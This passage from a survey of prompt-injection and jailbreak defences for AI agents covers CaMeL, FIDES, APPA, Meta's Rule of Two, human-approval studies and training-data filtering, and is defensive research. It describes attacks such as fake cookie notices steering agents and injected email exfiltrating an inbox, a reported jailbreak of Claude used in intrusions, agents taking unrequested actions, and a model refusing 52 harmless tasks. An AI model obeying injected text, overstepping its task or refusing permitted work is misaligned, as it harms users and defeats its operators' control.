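| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

(Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. On the other 45, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either version.)

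GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL made it complete fewer tasks and brought no measurable gain in security. CaMeL may still be useful for GPT-5.5, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a stronger attacker might have succeeded. CaMeL's guarantee is most valuable against attacks that a benchmark does not contain.

CaMeL is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead writes a long program with a branch for each situation it expects. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent retained up to 57 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, but it needed five attempts at each task. With one attempt, it completed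 28 percent of the same 109 tasks.

Screen content can also steer such an agent into the wrong branch of its plan. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one can lead the agent to an attacker's website. The team tried two detectors, one that checked the screen against the page's underlying code and one that asked a second model for confirmation, but attacks still got past both.

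CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses a different weakness. CaMeL checks its policies one action at a time while the program is running, so it may detect a missing approval only at the last step. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks them all before the program starts. A company could require, for example, that no path disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

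### Information-flow control without a fixed plan

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a long-established method of tracking where data come from and restricting where they may go. FIDES, a Microsoft system, uses the same method without a fixed plan. It lets the agent read outside text when needed, but then restricts what the agent may do next. This suits tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds.

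*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defences lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because it counts a blocked action as a failure, while many real agents would ask a person to approve it. An agent with labels has to ask only about actions that break a policy. Even a basic version needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, without completing fewer tasks.

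Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, partly because it can ask the user to endorse a source once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving each job. But the agent then trusts everything in the email, so the user has to notice any injection in it.

Another system, APPA, creates a temporary copy of the agent to read the outside text. The copy can return only a form with restricted fields, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, and APPA then discards the copy. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, recorded no successful attack in 1,320 runs. On their set of office tasks, APPA completed 88 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model. Versions with permissive policies completed 90 to 92.5 percent, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 percent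 of runs.

This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's, but the team wrote both the office tasks and the policies that protected them. The runs also repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent trials would be. An injection can still make the temporary copy choose a false value from the list, such as "minor" for an urgent complaint.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because it can reword a text, act on it or store it in memory without copying any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that conventional tracking misses the influence of text that isn't copied. A system can avoid the problem by applying the restrictions on everything a model has read to everything it writes, but the agent soon loses permission to do most things. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), researchers still need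 rules for relaxing labels safely, and existing methods can slow agents considerably.

### Least privilege and Meta's Rule of Two

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data that its task requires. In the 97 easier combinations in the banking tests, the attack needed a tool or a file that the user's task did not, so an agent without that access could not have carried it out. In the other 47, the agent could have carried out the attack with the same tools it needed for the task, for instance by changing the recipient of a payment.

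Someone has to decide which permissions each task requires, and the restrictions can also stop legitimate work. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's permission checks stopped most of the attacks that had worked, but the agent completed far fewer of its tasks. Red Hat describes a related method in which agents without privileges convert outside text into a few approved types of data for a privileged agent. The privileged agent sometimes does worse because the conversion removes context it needed.

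Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for deciding which combinations of access are too dangerous. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted content
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

An email assistant that can read messages from untrusted senders, access private data and send email could follow instructions in a malicious message to search the inbox and send what it finds to the attacker. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to approve each outgoing message. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

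Meta does not report how many attacks the rule prevents or how many tasks it makes impossible. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, so an injection can still falsify an answer, and an agent without private data can still send spam. Many useful assistants need all three abilities, in which case Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

### Human confirmation

Several of these designs leave the decision to a person when the software cannot make it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people make these decisions. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

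| How participants gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Approved actions that a model had flagged | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model in the middle row flagged all seven unrequested actions. Participants saw them all and still approved 46 percent. Even a perfect detector would therefore have offered limited protection if it left the decision to these users.

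Setting rules in advance did not help much, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Asking more often blocked little of the required work, since participants who were asked to approve every action still allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions.

The agent generated these actions without an attacker's involvement. Some were plausibly helpful, and 88 percent of the participants asked to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. People might be more suspicious of a payment to a stranger, but an attacker could also make a harmful action look routine. Participants had no real money or data at risk, which may have made them less careful.

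Real incidents show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents harming users' files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A better request would describe the effect, and labels could reduce the number of requests so that users have time to read them.

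### What ordinary usefulness scores overlook

A defence can also do harm by making a model ignore text it needs. University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains a study of this problem presented at ICML that year. Suppose a user asks for a translation of several product reviews, and one contains an instruction to the model. The model can obey the instruction, translate it like the rest of the review, or leave it out. A security test counts the last two outcomes as successes, although the translation is incomplete if the model leaves the instruction out.

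A translation that leaves out a sentence can easily still score well for usefulness because the rest reads well. Many tests also use injections unrelated to the task. If the injected text tells the model to print a certain word and the model doesn't, the tester cannot tell whether the model treated the text as data or discarded it.

The researchers therefore wrote injections whose content affects the correct answer. In one example, the model has to list the universities mentioned in a document, and the injection asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the injection answers "California". One that treats the question as data adds Stanford to its list, while one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

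They tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting on 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. None scored high on both measures:

| Model and defence | Injections not obeyed | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
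| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally good on security alone, but they differ on the 574 examples where the unprotected Llama model obeyed the injection. With SecAlign, the model handled the injected text correctly in 54 percent of these examples and ignored it in 37 percent. With DefensiveTokens, it handled the text correctly in 27 percent and ignored it in 60 percent.

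The injections contain harmless questions, so the security figures are a poor guide to how often a harmful injection would succeed. The lost content matters even when nobody is attacking, because ordinary emails quote requests and software manuals contain commands. The operator of a translation service might prefer to risk the system obeying an occasional instruction, while the operator of an agent that makes payments might prefer to lose some text.

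Training can reduce the trade-off. The University of Illinois researchers used SecAlign to train a model to prefer treating an injection as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of training, the share of content kept rose from 46.5 to 83.2 percent, while security stayed above 99 percent.

### Why jailbreaks need different measures

CaMeL works because it can separate a trusted request from untrusted text. In a jailbreak, the attacker makes the request, so a plan based on it would only help the attacker. Labels do not help either, because the user is the intended reader of the answer. If the answer contains instructions for making a weapon, the harm begins when the user receives it.

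Limiting an agent's actions helps when someone jailbreaks it to attack other people. An agent without internet access cannot break into another company's computers, whatever its user asks, but it could still explain to the user how to do so.

Developers can make jailbreaks harder to repeat by suspending accounts. The Gandalf results suggested that cutting attackers off early can stop many attacks that the detectors would have missed. How well suspensions work against people who open new accounts depends on checking identities and linking accounts that belong to the same person.

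Developers can also review conversations later. A reviewing model does not have to answer within a second, so it can be slower and more capable than a live filter. It can read all of a user's conversations together, which may reveal a harmful project that the user has split into innocent-looking questions. Someone who spreads the questions across unconnected accounts may still escape notice.

Later review can block an attacker's accounts, but its main weakness is that it may come too late to prevent a break-in. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them, but the attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets. Discovering one case also doesn't show how many others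 a company has missed.

A developer can also offer sensitive abilities only to people whose identity and work it has checked. This could reduce false alarms from classifiers for dangerous topics, since those false alarms mainly affect legitimate specialists. A developer could release one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, and give only verified researchers the less restricted version. Verification cannot rule out a dishonest researcher or a stolen account. To know how much misuse verification prevents, a developer would need to test both the identity checks and the behaviour of verified users.

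All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, so they do not work once anyone can download it and run it privately. The developer can then only try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of additional training on such material. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web or its user already has the right documents. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from general science. Filtering is harder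 to apply to computer intrusion, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.
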